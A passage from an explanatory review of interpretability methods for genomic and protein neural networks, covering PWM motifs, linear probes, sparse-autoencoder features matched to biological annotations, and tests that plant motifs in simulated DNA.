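Other motifs have little information at any position. In the codebook project, the most accurate matrix for dozens of factors had few or no positions that required a particular letter. When Jolma and colleagues sharpened these matrices, the predictions almost always got worse. A filter that had learned such a motif correctly would have a logo that looks like noise, so a researcher who prefers filters with tall, clear letters would discard it.

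Some proteins respond to many weak sites close together. The usual way of scanning DNA with a PWM keeps the best score in a window, which ignores this. The alternative is to convert each score to a relative affinity and add them up:

total affinity = Σᵢ 2^score(*i*)

In the invented four-letter matrix, TGAC scores 6.1 and TGGC scores 4.1. One TGAC contributes 2^6.1, or about 69, to the total affinity, and each TGGC contributes about 17, so four copies of TGGC contribute as much as one TGAC. If we keep only the best score, the window with four TGGC sites gets 4.1 and the window with one TGAC gets 6.1. In the GHT-SELEX experiments, summing affinities over a 200-letter window gave considerably better predictions for some proteins, especially those that bind short or repetitive sequences.

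CXXC4 is an extreme case. Its motif is essentially the two letters CG, and it binds where many CGs occur close together, so a filter that responds to stretches rich in C and G would detect its binding sites well. Researchers tend to dismiss such filters, and filters for long runs of A and T, as responding to general composition. But the codebook project also found five proteins that prefer DNA rich in A and T. A composition filter may or may not detect a protein's binding sites, and comparing it with a PWM is a poor way to find out.

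PWMs are still useful despite these problems. Jolma and colleagues compared where 137 factors bind in the test tube with where they bind in living cells, and measured the overlap as the number of sites in both sets divided by the number in either. The median was 0.127, compared with 0.003 when they mismatched the proteins and 0.56 when they repeated the experiment in cells. Predictions from PWMs overlapped with the sites in cells about as well as the test-tube measurements did, and the exceptions were almost all proteins with long rows of zinc fingers. So for many factors, a PWM is a fair summary of what the protein recognises on its own. But the PWMs in this comparison were the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates for each protein, and an average database entry would do worse.

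### The missing CRP neuron

A network may also learn a motif well without needing a unit that represents it. For example, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why not just train for interpretability*, an independent researcher described spending a few months building a language model for bacterial DNA with neurons meant to be easy to interpret. Many of the neurons corresponded neatly to concepts he recognised.

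He expected to find a neuron for CRP and another for FNR, two proteins that help bacteria adapt to changes in their food and oxygen supply. Their motifs are 22-letter palindromes, meaning they read the same on both strands of DNA. Instead, he found a group of neurons, each active at one position in these palindromes.

This is an informal report without published data. He chose neurons by looking through them and using his own judgement, and he doesn't say how many he examined, how he located the binding sites, or whether CRP and FNR shared the same group of neurons. The case shows what can happen, but not how often.

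The way the model was trained may explain this. According to *Weird features in protein LLMs*, an earlier post by the same researcher, it learned by predicting the next letter. To do this inside a CRP site, it has to track its position. A neuron that is active at the seventh letter helps to predict the eighth, whereas a neuron that is equally active across all 22 letters doesn't. The researcher doesn't give this explanation himself, and it would need testing, but it suggests that the most useful way to divide a site for predicting the next letter may differ from the most useful way for a biologist.

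How such neurons would score depends on the procedure. If we collect the DNA around each point where a neuron is active and count the letters at each position, all 22 neurons could produce the full CRP motif, shifted by one letter each time, and the score would count 22 successes. If we instead check how much of each known CRP site a neuron covers, each covers 1 letter in 22, or about 5%, and the score would count 22 failures. The model is tracking its position within the site, and neither result shows this.

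How a network divides its input can also depend on its design. The researcher built some versions of his model to treat the two strands of DNA symmetrically. The unconstrained versions learned many features that responded the same way to a pattern on either strand. The symmetric versions trained much faster but never appeared to learn such features. If this is right, two models of the same DNA can represent the same information in different units, and a fixed list of motifs can't match both.

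### What a linear probe can show

The researcher concluded that linear probes, a popular way of looking for known concepts in biological models, are "bogus". A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To look for CRP, we would label each position in some DNA as inside or outside a CRP site, and then find weights that predict the label:

probe(*i*) = *c* + Σₖ *w*(*k*) · *h*(*k*, *i*)

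Here *h*(*k*, *i*) is the activation of neuron *k* at position *i*, and *w* and *c* are the weights and constant that the probe learns. If the result is above zero, the probe predicts that the position lies inside a site. When a probe predicts well, researchers often say that the model represents the concept, and they treat *w* as the concept's direction in the model's activations. The researcher objects that his model handled CRP well without using one direction for the whole motif.

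We can test this objection on a simplified version of his case. Suppose each of 22 neurons has an activation of 1 at its own position in a CRP site and 0 everywhere else. If we set every weight to 1 and *c* to −0.5, the probe gives 0.5 at every position inside a site and −0.5 at every position outside, so it is a perfect probe even though the model contains no CRP neuron.

We choose to look for the CRP site because biologists have a name for it, but the same neurons would allow equally perfect probes for its odd-numbered positions, or for positions 3, 8 and 21. There are about 4 million such combinations of positions, and it would be strange to say that the model has a concept for each of them.

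The model may depend little on the probe's direction, because deleting that direction from the activations barely changes them. At any position in a site, one neuron has an activation of 1 and the other 21 have 0. After the deletion, the active neuron still has 21/22, or about 0.95, and the others have about −0.05, so the activations still identify the exact position in the site.

So the objection holds against the stronger claim that the model uses the direction the probe found. But a probe does show that the information is present and easy to extract, and in this example the probe would be correct. A researcher who only wants to find CRP sites in new DNA could use it with confidence.

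Probes could also miss something that a model represents. In the earlier post, the researcher compared the activations of ESM-C, a public protein model, at every pair of positions. He looked at long alpha helices, which are coils that complete two turns about every seven amino acids. The activations had a pattern that repeated every seven amino acids, and they became less similar with distance along the helix. One explanation is that each activation is the sum of a part that represents the helix and a part that represents the position, in which case a probe could find the helix part. Another is that the directions that represent the helix slowly rotate along it, in which case a probe trained at one end might fail at the other.

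He didn't train a probe to find out which explanation is right. He also warns that such patterns may come from the protein rather than from anything the model has learned. For example, a model that assigned a random vector to every stretch of six amino acids would show a clear pattern for any protein that contains the same sequence twice.

### Guessing a model's concepts or discovering them

If a model's units may differ from ours, it is unclear whether we can design a network to have readable ones. In the post that prompted the comment about CRP, the author argues that we mostly can't, because a network trained on the world will pick up the world's own divisions. The author compares a designer who guesses those divisions in advance to someone drawing a map of New York City without looking at it. The post gives the example of decision trees, which are easy to read when small. In the 2000s,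 researchers combined many of them into random forests, which turned out to be about as hard to interpret as today's networks.

The author argues that a rough guess is hard to improve because a wrong guess gives almost no information about how to fix it. The designer can see from the messy result that the guess was wrong, but not which of its many details to change. The author calls this a "single bit" of feedback.

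The researcher with the DNA model thought his experience supported this view. He could never have guessed his model's concepts beforehand, and the most helpful tool was the one that compared activations without assuming what they represented. But guessing and checking had also partly worked, since he had made the neurons more readable by trying different activation functions for several months.

A researcher who worked on a paper about circuit sparsity objected to the post more directly. Sparse autoencoders rely on a very crude guess that only a few features should be active at once. If a guess had to be right in every detail to be useful, sparse autoencoders would find random sparse patterns. But he thinks their features are closer to the model's real concepts than single neurons are, though still imperfect.

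The paper's second guess is that each feature should interact with only a few others. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that setting most of a network's weights to zero is a straightforward way to guarantee this, if we treat its neurons as the features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) reports that transformers trained this way contain circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a particular task) that researchers can explain down to individual neurons.

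The experiments also give more than a pass-or-fail result. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, researchers chose a set of simple tasks and cut the network down to the smallest circuit that could still perform each one. They could then compare circuit sizes between designs. Larger and sparser networks were more capable and had simpler circuits.

This is a good answer to the claim that guessing gives no useful feedback, but a weaker one to the claim that the guesses are wrong, because a small circuit doesn't necessarily use the model's natural concepts. A penalty that favours simple circuits, or one motif per filter, will tend to produce that structure whether or not the world is divided that way.

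Another participant in the discussion suggested judging whether a constraint is correct by its effect on the model's performance. A correct constraint should help, because it leaves the model fewer wrong possibilities to search through. A constraint should hurt performance only if it gets in the way of concepts the model needs. Weight sparsity does badly on this test so far. The participant estimated that it needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing power for the same result. The paper's co-author thought this was too pessimistic, since his team had done little to improve efficiency, and argued that a readable model that far behind the best ones would still be very valuable to study.

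The test gives mixed results in genomics. Exponential activations produced readable filters with little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that whole motifs are at least a workable unit for the first layer. ExplaiNN assumes that different motifs don't interact, which reduced its accuracy on gene-activating DNA in fruit flies. The symmetric DNA model trained much faster than the unconstrained one. Its constraint came from something biologists already knew for certain, that a protein can bind to a site on either strand.

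## Matching sparse-autoencoder features to biological annotations

If a network's neurons don't match the units biologists use, researchers can look for better units inside the network without changing it. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers then compare these features with annotations, such as database records of which part of a protein binds zinc, much as they compare filters with the motifs in JASPAR. SAE features match many more annotations than neurons do, but part of the gain comes from having more features to choose from, and the score still depends on what the database contains.

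### Why researchers moved from neurons to features

The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. Suppose two neurons represent three protein concepts in this way:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 1.0 | 0 |
| Signal peptide | −0.5 | 0.87 |
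| Kinase active site | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 has a value of −0.5, we can't tell whether the amino acid belongs to a signal peptide or a kinase site. The two neurons' values together do identify the concept, because each concept has its own direction. If we knew the three directions, we could replace the two ambiguous neurons with three features that each represent one concept.

This kind of packing works only if few concepts occur at the same position. An amino acid with both of the first two concepts would have values of 0.5 and 0.87, and the two contributions to neuron 1 would partly cancel. SAEs therefore assume that only a few features are active at any position.

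Features usually far outnumber neurons. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (2025) gives the example of expanding 480 neurons into about 20,000 nodes.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a paper on language models, sets out a common design called TopK:

features: *f* = TopK [ *W*_enc · (*x* − *b*) ]

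reconstruction: *x̂* = *W*_dec · *f* + *b*

loss = Σⱼ (*x*(*j*) − *x̂*(*j*))²

Here *x* is the list of activations at one position. The encoder *W*_enc turns it into a longer list with one number per feature, and TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder *W*_dec holds a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild *x*. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant *b* to make the reconstruction as close to *x* as possible.

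In the example with two neurons, an encoder that held the three directions would turn the signal peptide's activations into −0.5, 1.0 and −0.5. With *K* = 1, the SAE keeps only the 1.0. The decoder multiplies the signal peptide's direction by 1.0 and recovers the original activations exactly, so the loss is zero. Without a limit on the number of active features, an SAE with more features than neurons could copy its input without learning anything useful.

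An older design has no fixed *K*. It adds a penalty to the loss instead:

loss = reconstruction error + λ · Σᵢ |*f*(*i*)|

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. A newer variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of positions. With *K* = 10 and 1,000 positions, it keeps the 10,000 largest activations, so a complicated position could use 30 features and a simple one only 2.

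Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used the penalty on ESM-2, a protein model. Their version has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers, which they call neurons. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on activations from 5 million proteins. When they replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, ESM-2 kept at least 98% of the predictive accuracy that it would lose if that output were all zeros. Zeroing the output is an easy baseline to beat, but the result does show that the features preserve most of what ESM-2 uses.

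The loss contains no biological labels, so nothing in the training pushes features to match annotations.

### Precision, recall and F1

To score a feature, researchers have to turn its activations into yes-or-no predictions. Simon and Zou scaled each feature to a maximum of 1 and counted it as "on" wherever its activation exceeded a threshold. They took their labels from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database of proteins, and calculated three quantities:

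precision = labelled positions where the feature is on / all positions where it is on

recall = labelled positions where the feature is on / all labelled positions

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Suppose a database labels 10 domains (functional parts of proteins), each 100 amino acids long. A feature is on at 20 amino acids, with two in each of eight domains and four outside any domain. Its precision is 16/20 = 0.8, but its recall is only 16/1,000 = 0.016, so its F1 is about 0.03 even though it found eight of the ten domains.

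Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is on anywhere inside it. They still calculate precision by amino acid. In the example, recall becomes 8/10 = 0.8, and F1 rises to 0.8. One of their real features is on at two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain. Its recall is 0.011 by amino acid and 1.0 by domain, with perfect precision.

The domain-level score is more sensible for features that detect small parts of large domains, but it doesn't measure how much of the domain a feature represents. If the 22 neurons that each followed one position in a bacterial CRP site were active nowhere else, each would have an F1 of about 0.09 with ordinary recall and 1.0 with domain-level recall.

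A feature can also score well by detecting something else in the same proteins. Suppose a domain makes up 60% of every protein in a family, and a feature is active throughout those proteins. Its precision is 0.6, its domain-level recall is 1.0, and its F1 is 0.75. We might call it a domain detector when it detects the protein family. With Simon and Zou's cutoff of F1 above 0.5, this can happen for any domain that covers more than a third of its proteins.

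### Results on protein models

Simon and Zou tested 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. The table gives the highest counts for any layer. The shares are calculated from the counts.

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of units that match | 14% | 25% |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 |
| Share of the 433 concepts | 3% | 33% |

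The SAE has 55 times as many matching units, but it also has 32 times as many units overall. The share that match rises only from 14% to 25%, and 25% may be too high. Simon and Zou say elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of features. Their method counts feature-concept pairs, so the count of 2,548 matching features may include some features more than once. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features for an SAE analysis of ESM-2, which may be a revised count.

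The number of concepts matched is the more impressive result. An SAE with more units has more chances to match a concept, but size alone can't explain the increase, because SAEs trained on a version of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none of the Swiss-Prot concepts.

The comparison is still somewhat biased against the neurons. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that matched the annotations best, whereas each layer has only one set of neurons. They also counted only high activations, so a neuron that represents a concept with a strongly negative value would score badly. These choices probably widened the gap, but it seems too large for them to explain fully.

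*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) linked features to Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. The features of every SAE tested, and those of the transcoders, were more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons. Transcoders are related networks that learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. According to MIT, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

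Gujral and colleagues used the language model Claude to compare the features with what biologists know about each protein and describe them in plain English. A critic quoted by Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* objected, "We've got AI interpreting AI." The worry is reasonable, since a fluent description can be wrong, but researchers can test a description by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 features. Claude wrote each description from one set of proteins, then used it to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

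Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, relied less on matching features to annotations. Their project, InterProt, applied TopK SAEs with up to 16,384 features to a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, about 80 times the size of Simon and Zou's model. They combined manual inspection with linear probes on four prediction tasks, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes. Inspecting the features with the largest weights in a probe shows what its predictions depend on, and this led Adams and colleagues to features for heat stability and for the signals that direct proteins to the cell nucleus. The probes test whether features are useful for a task, which an F1 score doesn't, but the researchers still had to decide what each feature represented.

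### Results on DNA models

*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, a 2025 workshop paper, trained TopK SAEs on the early convolutional layers of Borzoi, a network that predicts gene activity and related measurements from DNA. It used the MEME Suite, the collection of programs that includes Tomtom, to turn the features into PWMs and compare them with transcription factor databases. Hundreds of PWMs had significant matches.

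Matching SAE features to annotations gives an any-match score with features in place of filters, so it has the same weaknesses. A count of matches also doesn't show how many features failed to match. An SAE could help if it joins fragments spread across several filters, but a database match alone can't confirm that.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared features with individual binding sites instead of whole motifs. It trained SAEs on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small language model of human DNA, and used JASPAR's sites on chromosome 14 as labels. Precision was fairly high, but recall varied. We would expect high precision and low recall if a feature detects only some variants of a motif. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from scanning the DNA with PWMs.

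The broadest comparison is *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a study for ICML 2026, which scored features from Evo 2 on 55 evaluations of human genomic concepts. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations on 42 of them (76%), and 26 of those 42 had an F1 above 0.7. The other 16 did not reach that level, so we shouldn't treat the features from all 42 as clean detectors.

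The results also depended on how the researchers trained the SAE. Features from Evo 2's middle layers scored highest, and training on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the recovery of human concepts. A low score can therefore reflect a poor choice of layer or training data rather than something missing from Evo 2.

*Interpreting Evo 2* describes an earlier case in which researchers chose a layer by eye. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. It used BatchTopK with 32,768 features and took half the DNA from bacteria and similar organisms and half from organisms with complex cells. Goodfire found features for protein-coding DNA, for RNA molecules that help to build proteins, and for coils and sheets in the encoded proteins. It checked many of these features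 with domain-level F1. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the paper on the model, also lists features for transcription factor binding sites.

### Searching from the concept

With a text model, researchers often start from a feature, collect the passages that activate it most, and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. This is hard with DNA, because even an expert can't tell what a few hundred letters do by looking at them. The Evo 2 team therefore also started from concepts that a DNA model would probably learn, such as coding DNA, and searched for the features that represent them.

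The method takes a long stretch of DNA, perhaps 100,000 letters, and calculates a score for each feature *k*:

score(*k*) = average activation inside the concept − average activation outside it

It keeps the ten or so features with the highest scores as candidates, and the researchers then check them with F1. An invented example shows why the subtraction matters:

| What the feature detects | Average in coding DNA | Average elsewhere | Score |
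|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |
| Coding DNA | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| The first letters of a gene | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The feature for bacterial DNA has the highest average activation in coding DNA, so we would pick it if we looked only there. Subtracting its average outside coding DNA rules it out, because the two averages are almost equal.

However, the search would also miss the feature for the first letters of a gene. If that feature is active in every gene and nowhere else, its domain-level F1 is 1.0, but it is active at so few positions that its average activation is close to zero. The search favours features that cover much of the concept, whereas the domain-level score can also be high for features that mark only a small part of it.

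The search can also select a feature that responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. Coding DNA usually contains more G and C than other DNA, so a feature that responds to G and C would get a positive score. Comparing coding DNA with non-coding DNA of the same composition would rule this out.

Concept-first search is an efficient way to find a feature for a concept we already have in mind, but like a linear probe, it can't find concepts nobody thought to look for.

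### Choosing the best of thousands

For each layer, Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with up to 433 concepts at five thresholds, producing about 22 million F1 scores. With so many scores, some will be high by luck. Suppose every feature has a true F1 of 0.40 with some concept, but the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 because the sample of proteins is small. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 10,240 features will have a measured F1 of about 0.59. On new proteins, that feature's F1 will drop to about 0.40.

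Choosing features on one set of proteins and scoring them on another guards against lucky matches. Simon and Zou did this with two sets of 25,000 proteins and counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both, so their match counts are unlikely to be mainly due to luck. This step is essential when comparing SAE features with neurons or raw activations, because the side with more units has more chances to find a lucky match.

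But the two sets shouldn't share close relatives. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, so a feature that recognises one subfamily would pass the second test almost automatically if that subfamily had members in both sets. Simon and Zou don't describe any step to keep relatives in the same set.

Choosing an SAE by its annotation score favours the one that divides proteins most like Swiss-Prot does. Testing on new data doesn't remove this bias, because the chosen SAE may well score as high on new proteins. Another SAE might represent ESM-2 equally well and contain more features that biologists haven't named.

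Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested a single Evo 2 feature more stringently. The Evo 2 team had linked feature 19746 to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others.

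They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. After they smoothed and grouped the activations, the feature scored 0.636 on average. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79. The feature did nearly as well as the classifier even though the SAE found it without labels, which is a good result. But a researcher who had seen only the genomes where it worked cleanly would have overestimated its accuracy.

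The "prophage" label may also be too simple, because viral sequence isn't the only thing that activates the feature. It is also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences. Anthropic reports that the activation persisted when researchers scrambled the spacers but disappeared when they scrambled the repeats. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Evo 2 learned how viruses and bacterial immunity are related. A more modest explanation is that the feature responds to the repeats.

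This is a general risk with examples that researchers pick for display. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features by how accurately they classify known concepts, so visitors see the best matches first. *Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models must evaluate interpretability methods with more than anecdotes.

### Split concepts and missing labels

One concept often matches many features, about 18 on average judging from Simon and Zou's figures. Some of these features correspond to real subdivisions of the concept. For example, three features for the part of a kinase that binds its target were active at slightly different places within that part. Three other features matched a barrel-shaped domain called TBDR, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to TBDR, while the others also responded to similar barrels in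 other proteins.

A score that counts all three as TBDR features hides this difference. It also can't show whether ESM-2 itself divides the concept this way or the SAE does so because it has room for thousands of features. Even perfect annotations wouldn't solve this problem. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) found with simulated data that superposed variables can't be identified if the variables behind the data are unknown.

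Unlabelled features are at least as large a problem as unlabelled filters were. Simon and Zou estimated that more than 80% of their features had no Swiss-Prot label. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) annotated 2,583 of the 4,608 features in one layer of the single-cell model Geneformer, leaving 44% without a label. The paper also checked whether unlabelled features tend to be active alongside labelled ones. This overlap may suggest what an unlabelled feature does, but two features can be active together and still represent different things.

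The list of known motifs to match features against can be very short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short protein motifs in complex organisms had about 350 entries in 2025, far fewer than a typical SAE has features.

There is some evidence that unlabelled features are meaningful. When Simon and Zou tested Claude's descriptions of features, how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was barely correlated (0.11) with how well its description predicted its activations. Adams and colleagues found features that helped predict whether hamster cells, which drug companies use to manufacture proteins, would produce a given protein, but had no clear biological explanation for them. An annotation score would count these features as failures, although a drug company might find them more useful than a feature for a domain it already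 knows about.

Missing labels also lower the scores of features that do have a match. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in certain enzymes. It was strongly active in one protein without a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, which counted as a false positive and reduced its precision. But another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif in that protein, so the activation was correct and the Swiss-Prot label was missing.

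Simon and Zou say that such false positives often turn out to be missing annotations, but we shouldn't assume this without checking. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that at least two models identified as prophages but that the reference data didn't list. They judged only 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. The remaining 191 had weak evidence, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. These predictions came from classifiers rather than SAE features, but any unexpected feature activation needs the same checking.

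### A viral enhancer in a model trained without viruses

The best case for matching features to annotations comes from *Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint from the University of Oxford. It trained SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA language models, and found features for more than 100 kinds of annotation. One was for the CMV enhancer, a piece of cytomegalovirus DNA that increases the activity of the virus's genes. This was odd because the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data.

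The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, so the match was not a coincidence. The model had seen viral DNA in sequences that were supposed to contain none. The CMV enhancer may have got into those sequences because biologists often insert it into cells to switch on a gene they want to study.

The match therefore led to a discovery about the training data that nobody had put into the SAE or the annotations. A meaningless feature is unlikely to have done this. The match also shows that comparing features with known annotations can do more than confirm what biologists already know, because the enhancer was well known but its presence in this model was unexpected.

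In a table of scores, however, the feature would have been one success among more than 100. It was valuable because the researchers asked why the model had learned it and checked their answer against the training data. Anthropic likewise calls for standards that go beyond database matching and might include targeted experiments on the features.

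## Tests with planted motifs and other known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns that matter in real DNA, so researchers often plant motifs in artificial DNA, train a network on it, and check whether the interpretation finds them. Koo and Eddy used this approach to show that a network's design largely determines whether its filters represent whole motifs or fragments. The same approach can test attribution scores and attention maps, and it can test sparse autoencoders using artificial activations in place of DNA. Some methods that had looked reliable in easier tests have failed tests of this kind. However, the approach assumes that the network has learned the planted answer, and good results on artificial data may not carry over to real DNA.

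### Building a simulation

A researcher builds a simulation by generating background sequences, planting motifs in them and labeling each sequence according to a rule. The background can be random letters or shuffled real DNA. Each planted copy can be the motif's best-matching sequence or a sample from its PWM. The rule may require only that a motif is present, or it may also specify the order and spacing of motifs. *BaGGLS* (2025), for example, plants the two halves of the REST motif in a specific order and with a specific spacing.

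*Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* describes a simple simulation with 60,000 sequences of 200 letters:

| Sequences | ELF1 motif | SIX5 motif | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 or 2 copies | None | Negative |
| 20,000 | None | 1 or 2 copies | Negative |
| 20,000 | 1 or 2 copies | 1 or 2 copies | Positive |

Some sequences in all three groups also contain AP-1 or TAL1 motifs as decoys, which have no effect on the label. If an interpretation marks these motifs as important, either the interpretation is wrong or the network has learned something it shouldn't have.

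A network could classify every held-out sequence correctly by adding up evidence for ELF1 and SIX5, without learning an interaction between them. The paper takes a small network's perfect accuracy on these sequences as a sign that it learned the interaction. But suppose a network gives one point if ELF1 is present and one point if SIX5 is present, regardless of the number of copies, and predicts a positive above 1.5 points. It would make no mistakes, even though neither motif changes how many points the other is worth.

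Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Look at the Loss*, designed a simulation to detect false interactions. They planted GATA1 and TAL1 motifs and compared two kinds of label. One kind adds the separate effects of the two motifs, and the other gives the motifs a larger combined effect than that sum. Any interaction that a method reports for the additive labels is false.

### Counting what an interpretation misses

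On real DNA, researchers can check some of the patterns an interpretation finds, but they can't count the ones it misses without a full list of correct answers. In a simulation they have that list, so they can calculate recall as well as precision.

Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, used planted motifs to test SATORI, a method that uses the attention between a network's filters to infer which motifs interact. They generated 60,000 sequences of 300 letters. Positive sequences contained three interacting pairs of motifs, with the two members of each pair 8 to 15 letters apart. Negative sequences contained one to three motifs, at least 40 letters apart.

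One of their datasets had 25 motifs and 60 interacting pairs. The basic network classified its sequences with an AUC of 0.88, but SATORI's inferred pairs had an F1 of only 0.33. Someone who knew the 25 motifs could get the same F1 by listing all 300 possible pairs, since 60 would be correct and none would be missing. SATORI had a harder job, because it first had to identify the motifs with Tomtom. Still, a fairly accurate network doesn't guarantee a reliable list of interactions.

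The design of the data may be partly to blame. Positive sequences contain six planted motifs and negative ones at most three, so a network could do well by counting motifs without learning which motifs form pairs.

Better predictions also didn't reliably lead to better interpretations. Adding a recurrent layer raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.96, but the F1 rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Deeper networks classified more accurately than basic ones, but their inferred interactions were slightly less accurate. On real DNA, a researcher would probably choose the deeper network without knowing that it inferred interactions less accurately.

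Jabeen and Ben-Hur also tried a penalty that makes each position attend to fewer others. In the simulations, this made the inferred interactions more precise. On DNA from human promoters, the regions just before genes, the penalty increased the number of interactions that SATORI reported. We can't tell from the count alone whether the extra interactions are real, but the simulations give us some reason to trust them.

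### A thousand sets of rules

Results from one simulation may depend on its particular motifs and rules. The 2025 preprint *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* therefore simulated more than 1,000 genetic architectures (ways for motifs to determine an outcome).

A single convolutional layer was enough to discover the motifs. The preprint attributes this to how the layer shares gradients among neighbouring letters during training, when gradients determine the corrections to the network. The result also fits Koo and Eddy's explanation, because a network with only one convolutional layer has no later one to assemble motifs from fragments.

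Most of the networks, including those with attention, recurrent layers or several convolutional layers, could also model interactions between motifs. Their relative performance depended on the genetic architecture and the number of sequences. Reading motifs from filters and from gradients gave overlapping but different sets, so a score based only on filters would have missed motifs that the gradients revealed in the same data.

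The preprint concludes that most networks are interpretable to some extent when the generative model, the assumed process that produces the data, is correctly specified. This condition holds automatically in a simulation. Nobody knows the process that produces real DNA, although the preprint also reports a check of its findings on one experimental dataset.

### Finding the motifs but missing the rule

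Attribution scores can identify planted motifs but misrepresent how they work together. *Beyond Motif Localization* tested five attribution methods on artificial DNA with known rules about order, spacing and logic. It checked whether the methods gave high scores to the letters in motifs and whether the scores, including their signs, were consistent with the labeling rule. The methods located motifs well, but their scores were often inconsistent with the rule when it required several motifs together or depended on context.

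*Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* gives an example in which a positive sequence can contain GCTCAT or CGCTTG, but not both. For a negative sequence that contained both of these and a third planted pattern, the methods scored the three patterns either all positive or all negative. Neither result reveals the rule, because scores for one sequence cannot show that GCTCAT helps when CGCTTG is absent and hurts when it is present. A researcher would have to compare different sequences to discover this.

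Conversely, attention maps can show rules that don't exist. *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics* found that the maps for individual sequences produced many false interactions on artificial data, whatever the network's design.

### More realistic artificial DNA

In most of these simulations, motifs appear at random positions in random DNA. In real regulatory DNA, many motifs tend to occur near the centre of a regulatory region and alongside certain other motifs. *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2021) describes a way to simulate DNA that keeps these patterns and has motifs at known positions.

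Prakash and colleagues started with 400-letter stretches of human DNA that were open in one type of cell (the positives) and stretches that were open only in other types (the negatives). One program found motifs that were more common in the positives, and a second located every copy of them in both groups. They then shuffled each positive sequence, keeping the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters, and put the motif copies back in their original positions. The shuffling destroys any motifs that the programs missed.

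To make the negatives, they shuffled positive sequences and inserted the negatives' own motif copies. This gave both groups similar GC content, so a network couldn't tell them apart by composition. They then scanned all the sequences again for motifs that the shuffling had created by chance.

They did this for five cell types and trained two networks on each dataset, one based on a later version of DeepSEA and one based on Basset. They then compared 19 versions of attribution methods by ranking the letters of each sequence by importance and checking whether the letters in motifs ranked highest.

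One of the methods was based on GradCAM, which researchers developed for images. GradCAM gives each filter *k* a single weight and uses it at every position:

weight(*k*) = (1/*L*) Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*A*(*k*, *i*)

importance(*i*) = max [ 0, Σₖ weight(*k*) · *A*(*k*, *i*) ]

Here *A*(*k*, *i*) is the filter's activation at position *i*, *L* is the number of positions, and *y* is the network's output. The derivative measures how much the output would change if that activation changed slightly. A simpler method, gradient times activation, multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of by the average derivative.

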